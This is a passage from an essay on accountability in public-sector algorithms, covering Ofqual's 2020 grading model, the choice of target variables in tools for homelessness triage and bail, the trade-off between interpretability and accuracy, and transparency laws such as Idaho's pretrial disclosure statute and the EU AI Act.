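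Coyle also says that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the government had publicly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation, but official documents show that it had. On 23 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament in a written statement that the distribution of grades would follow a similar pattern to other years. He gave Ofqual an instruction to the same effect in the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Ofqual's chief regulator. The government published the letter on 3 April, according to the page for Williamson's *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020). In late July, Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) again told schools to expect national results broadly in line with previous years. Ofqual withheld only the precise details of the model until results day,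 to stop schools from working out their results early.

In a message written before the results and published by Schools Week (2021), a correspondent also warned that judging students on their schools' past attainment would build inequality into the system and penalise improving schools. Ofqual confirmed in a factsheet that the model would ignore trends in schools' results, because few schools' results rose or fell steadily enough to predict from.

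The government had stated its aims without deciding which should take priority if they conflicted. Williamson recalled in his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (2020) that his "over-riding priority" had been for students to receive grades that reflected their work. Yet he had also asked for a stable distribution of grades. Ofqual said the main purpose of adjusting the grades was fairness, since students with generous teachers would otherwise have had an advantage over those with strict ones. A strong student at a low-performing school could reply that it was unfair to lower her grade because of other people's results.

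Ofqual had even considered how easy the model would be to explain when it chose it. Published aims and a fairly simple method did not prevent the uproar, which began once students saw their own grades. That fits Coyle's view that transparency is uncomfortable, but it also suggests that stating an aim achieves little unless people can see who will lose from it. Ofqual had tested its models on 2019 data and might have been able to show in advance how they would treat high achievers at low-performing schools. Ministers could then have debated that harm before it affected real students.

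### Choices hidden in the target

A formal objective can also make a political choice look like a technical detail. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, give the example of the Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California. It uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will make heavy, expensive use of public services in the next year. The county can then give them priority for permanent housing and reduce its costs.

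Cost may be a defensible target, because people who cost a lot may also need a lot of help, and any savings could pay for other programmes. But young people might cost little now and suffer more over the long term, and women, immigrants and minorities might have lower costs for reasons unrelated to need. The tool's creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage". Levy and her co-authors reply that it can be objective only after someone has decided which outcome to predict. If officials have not made that decision, the model's builders make policy when they choose the target variable.

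Risk scores for bail raise a similar problem. Abebe and colleagues explain that some of these tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court appointment, although the legal question is whether the person will flee or hurt someone. Many people miss appointments because they lack transport or are confused about the date. A judge who sees the word "risk" may not realise that the score also covers these missed appointments.

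Officials can also use an algorithm to avoid blame. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had followed the rules decision-makers gave it.

Critics did find the choices in all these cases, and a target variable is easier to find than a caseworker's private preference. The record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues propose would make such choices even easier to find, if someone looked for them.

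Even a priority that officials announce can have effects nobody discussed. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of distributing scarce help. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Under weighting, it reserves a share of the help for each category.

They apply both to October 2024 data on the shelter population of a large North American city, assuming that officials put families ahead of single adults. Refugee claimants do better than other people under this policy, although it never mentions them. If there is housing for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants get it under strict ranking, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. Refugee claimants therefore have a 26% better chance, though an official might dismiss the gap because it is only about one percentage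 point. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%.

The relative gap under strict ranking depends on who is in the top category. As long as the homes run out before everyone in that category has one, a group's chance of housing is

(homes ÷ people in the top category) × share of the group in the top category

The first term is the same for every group, so it cancels when we compare two groups. If half of one group and a tenth of another are in the top category, members of the first are five times as likely to get a home. The ratio moves towards one as the supply grows beyond the top category. Moon and Guha warn that relative gaps can become arbitrarily large when resources are scarce, but in this model that requires a group to be almost absent from the top category. Their example is much less extreme, and they chose its 70/30 split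 arbitrarily.

In *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026), Albiston, Breaux and colleagues describe similar concerns among the 78 people who attended the workshop in November 2024. Participants said decisions about measurement often contain political judgements, which acquire a "veneer of objectivity". They also noted that there is no "code court" to rule on whether a program has interpreted a law correctly.

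The participants thought it was impossible to remove all ambiguity from such systems. They discussed, as one strategy, automating less of the judgement, so that the system supplies information and a human operator interprets it and adjusts the decision. This would let a caseworker consider facts that no formula covers, but it would also give her back some of the choice between aims, and the public would find that choice harder to see.

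## What explanations can and cannot do for accountability

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three stages. Officials must tell people who can question them what they did, must explain or justify it, and may then face sanctions or have to put things right. Explanation tools can provide information about a model, but researchers disagree about how reliable that information is and how much accuracy is lost to obtain it.

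### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

In her Brookings essay, Coyle gives two reasons why explainability is not enough. One is the problem of unstated aims. The other, she argues, is that larger and more complex models generally perform better but are harder to understand. She thinks black boxes will often be most useful in policy areas where many influences interact, so governments will have to hold them to account by monitoring their results. She says governments do surprisingly little of this.

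In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

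Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a machine-learning model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show that simple models can match the best black boxes.

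Rudin also opposes keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a judge may not know which. It can also match for the wrong reasons. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in US data, so a defendant's being Black might appear as the reason for a predicted arrest, even though the black box never used race. Babic and Cohen (2023) also distrust these explanations, but they think interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine for example, and that it is better to face this trade-off openly.

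A short piece of mathematics in Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, shows why both sides can find examples. Let H be all the models a developer could choose from, and let C be those that people can read. Every model in C is also in H, so

lowest loss in C ≥ lowest loss in H

The best readable model cannot have a lower loss than the best model overall, but the two can be equal. Many different models often have almost the same loss, and if one of them is readable, choosing it barely increases the loss. For each problem, developers have to find out whether such a model exists.

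In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues looked for such models in two policy settings. In one, a Portuguese school wants to predict which students will fail, and can offer extra tutoring to a quarter of them. In the other, tax assessors in King County, Washington, want to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, and can inspect a quarter of them. The researchers trained three types of black box and four types of interpretable model on 1,044 student records and 21,613 house sales.

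They measured accuracy over all cases and precision among the quarter with the highest scores. For the school, precision is the share of students chosen for tutoring who would have failed.

| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Education, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Education, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Housing, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Housing, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

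The interpretable models did about as well as the black boxes, except on precision in housing. If assessors inspected 1,000 houses selected using the best black box, about 850 would be above the price threshold, compared with about 780 using the best interpretable model. Most of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which also counts the many houses that nobody would inspect.

Bell and colleagues then tested how well people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each person one black-box model and one interpretable model. Participants predicted the model's output for a particular student or house and named the feature that most influenced its output overall. On average, they did about equally well with both kinds of model, with no statistically significant difference on either task. Participants also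 found the interpretable models more confusing. People who saw a decision tree diagram often assumed the top feature was the most important, even when it was not.

Some participants in the study misunderstood the second task, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. The black box that participants saw was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its precision in housing was 0.78, the same as the single decision tree's, so the study does not show how well people would understand the most precise black box, which scored 0.85. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people will understand a model just because its structure is simple.

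Fazelpour argues that even when a readable model is less accurate, officials may not have to choose between good decisions and the values that interpretability serves, because the model is only one part of how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose a black box is right in 85 cases out of 100, and caseworkers cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. A readable model is right in only 82, but caseworkers correct six of its 18 mistakes and add none of their own. The office then makes 88 correct decisions with the readable model, compared with 85 with the black box.

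These numbers are invented, and real staff may do worse, as most judges did in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail research. An agency would need to test its model and staff together to know whether it had gained anything. Grote and Buchholz likewise argue that many supposedly inescapable trade-offs in machine learning are "false dogmas".

This argument weakens Coyle's claim about performance more than her claim about objectives. A better process might make decisions more accurate and easier to understand, but it cannot give the same home to two families. Fazelpour accepts that officials will still face conflicts between values.

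### Explained decisions that people still reject

People can understand how an algorithm reached a decision and still think the decision was wrong. In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) describe three government systems that met strong opposition.

The Dutch system SyRI combined personal data from several public agencies to look for fraud. Few people objected to catching fraudsters, but many objected that the system could treat anyone as a suspect and singled out whole neighbourhoods. The British government used an algorithm to decide which visa applications needed more scrutiny, and critics feared it would mean "speedy boarding for white people". Officials might have been able to explain why one applicant faced extra checks, but the critics worried about the pattern across all applicants. In US courts, critics of reoffending scores pointed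 to higher predicted risks for Black defendants.

De Bruijn and his co-authors call these problems "wicked", meaning that the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about what would count as a solution. They expect the public to distrust even a good explanation of a decision that is both politically contentious and serious. If a decision is neither, few people will want an explanation. People may accept a serious decision more readily when the subject is less political, but a refusal can make it political. A firm denied a subsidy, for instance, has a reason to attack the subsidy policy itself.

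The authors chose the cases to illustrate failures to explain AI-based decisions and did not measure how explanations affected trust. All three systems were also opaque to some degree, so the cases cannot show how people would have reacted to a full and accurate explanation. But some people objected to what the governments were doing, such as treating everybody as a potential fraudster, and a clearer account of the model would not have answered those objections.

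De Bruijn and colleagues propose seven strategies, most of which move attention away from the model. Officials should explain the decision itself, as judges give reasons for a verdict, and not treat a score as sufficient reason. They could work with affected groups to choose which variables an algorithm uses and which decisions it may make, and then publish how they chose. Designers should agree on the values they want to protect and test the system against them. Regulators and internal review committees could audit algorithms, and professionals could judge some of the same cases themselves and investigate any differences. Agencies could also run competing algorithms, trained on separately collected data, and pass a case to a human when the results differ.

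Competing algorithms can expose errors in prediction but may all have the same disputed aim. Two models that predict repayment might both refuse the café owner's loan, and she could still argue that the scheme should save jobs. Negotiating the design with affected groups would let her make that argument before the scheme began. But it would require consensus among people who may have been able to compromise only because they never had to agree on an aim. De Bruijn and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies could take a lot of time and money and still fail.

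### Explaining an output and justifying an aim

Researchers who build explanation tools for governments usually have more practical uses in mind. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) list five such uses in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, drawing on more than a hundred projects. They illustrate these with systems that predict which police officers are most at risk of misconduct or unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer counselling or training.

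Explanations can help developers find errors in a system that gives officers risk scores, and help senior officers decide whether to trust it. They can also help staff decide whether to act on a prediction and what support to offer. Officers can use explanations of their own scores to dispute inaccurate data or lower their risk. These uses do not include justifying the aim of the policy.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that explanations of this kind leave out much of what citizens need to know. Officials could be asked to justify the result in an individual case, the rule that produced it, the choice of what to optimise, how well the system optimises it, and the system's effects on society. Explanation tools concentrate on the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, and calls this a "system-level justification".

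Pamuk applies this to "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and can revoke their visas. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. From a counterfactual explanation, a student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases. Pamuk thinks this would discourage free speech without showing whether the policy was justified. To judge that, the public would need to know how officials defined support for terrorism, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real supporter. Durham's police made a similar trade-off between errors when they built HART.

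Pamuk gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child will be mistreated. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate a family. The county published much of its data and methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool reduces or increases racial disparities. According to Pamuk, the tool's designers have promoted accuracy and equity without publicly justifying their choices or acknowledging the trade-offs, and county officials have not defended their goals in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

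This is only one county, and its openness did make it easier for outside researchers to have this debate than if the system had been secret. But the debate remained mostly academic. Pamuk warns that technical disclosure can make the public dependent on experts, who have to explain it and may have interests of their own.

Pamuk also uses a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to explain who should judge a justification. In forensic accountability, an assessor such as a court applies an existing standard. In agent-centred accountability, officials answer to the people they work for, who can choose the standard. Pamuk wants agent-centred accountability for public algorithms because they create winners and losers, as new policies do.

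### What the rules require

Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She also wants designers to state the value trade-offs in their systems so that others can debate them. She describes a case in which a trial court used a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison, even though neither the court nor the defendant knew how the tool had calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this use of the score.

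An interpretable model would have let the defendant check the calculation, but it would not have shown why the court should consider his risk of reoffending when setting his punishment, which depends on what sentencing is for. Busuioc's two recommendations therefore address different problems, and a government could follow the one about readable models while ignoring the one about trade-offs.

O'Shaughnessy considers which requirements lawmakers can realistically impose. He finds that explanation tools are often too complex for understaffed regulators to evaluate and too uncertain to show clearly whether a company has complied. The tools also cover only a small part of a system. Broad disclosure rules are easier to write and enforce, though they leave researchers and campaigners to interpret the disclosures.

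In 2019, Idaho passed a law that opened to the public all the documents, data and records used to build risk assessment tools for defendants awaiting trial, and stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets. The original bill would also have banned tools that were not "free from bias", but lawmakers and witnesses disagreed over what bias meant, who would test for it and whether Idaho had a problem. The bill passed almost unanimously after its sponsors dropped the ban.

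The transparency law was thus an agreement among people who disagreed about the reasons for it, much like the policies Coyle describes. Its effects are hard to detect. When O'Shaughnessy examined it more than three years later, the state's largest county was still using a revised version of its simple questionnaire. A national organisation had cited the law in a successful request for records, but the Idaho groups he consulted had no active campaigns devoted to these tools.

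Most of the other rules he studied apply to private companies, but they show what lawmakers tend to ask for.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Specific reasons for refusing credit | The applicant |
| US Federal Reserve guidance on models (2011, not binding) | Design choices, data sources and assumptions | Mainly reviewers within the bank |
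| Idaho law on pretrial tools (2019) | Everything used to build the tool | The public |
| Colorado insurance law (2021) | How insurers use outside data and algorithms | The state regulator |

The Federal Reserve's guidance comes closest to requiring a defence of a model's design. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent reviewers have enough expertise and influence to criticise a model and get it changed. But it is meant to protect banks from models that are wrong or misused, and the public does not take part in the review. Colorado's regulator had also proposed that insurers justify their use of algorithms in writing, although the law keeps the information they submit confidential. Under the Idaho law, anyone who reads the files could learn a tool's target variable, but officials do not have to defend that target.

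Rules about individual explanations can still influence which models organisations choose. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for refusing credit. It added that explanations based on an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough, which is similar to Rudin's objection. O'Shaughnessy suggests that the credit rules may lead lenders to favour interpretable models.

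Pamuk says European law also focuses on explaining outputs. Busuioc points out that the EU's data protection rules on fully automated decisions miss most high-stakes public uses of algorithms, because a human usually makes the final decision. According to Pamuk, Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their outputs. The Act also requires technical details such as design specifications and parameters. These details may help an expert work out what a system optimises, but Pamuk argues that the public also needs officials to explain why that is the right thing to optimise.

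Writing better requirements may not be enough to improve explanations. In an experiment reported in Tjaden (2025), *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, 124 participants developed explanations under six policy conditions. A policy's length affected how participants engaged with some of its requirements, but its purpose made no measurable difference, and the explanations were poor overall. O'Shaughnessy recommends that lawmakers state the purpose and intended audience of any explanation they require. That could help a regulator judge the explanation, but Tjaden's experiment gives little reason to expect that stating a purpose alone will lead developers to write better ones.

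### Citations of the article

There is little evidence of how Coyle and Weller's article has influenced this debate. Coyle cited it in "Socializing Data", where she developed its argument about unstated aims. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues cited it in their 2024 review, which makes a related point about employment services having to decide what to predict. FinRegLab, which studies technology in finance, published a short summary of Coyle's Brookings essay, saying that organisations using models, especially government agencies, need transparent governance because law and regulation don't reduce to clear goals for an algorithm.

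Busuioc and Pamuk both argue that people should openly debate the value choices in public algorithms, but neither cites Coyle and Weller's article. The similarity suggests that other scholars have found the same problem, not that they learned of it from the article.
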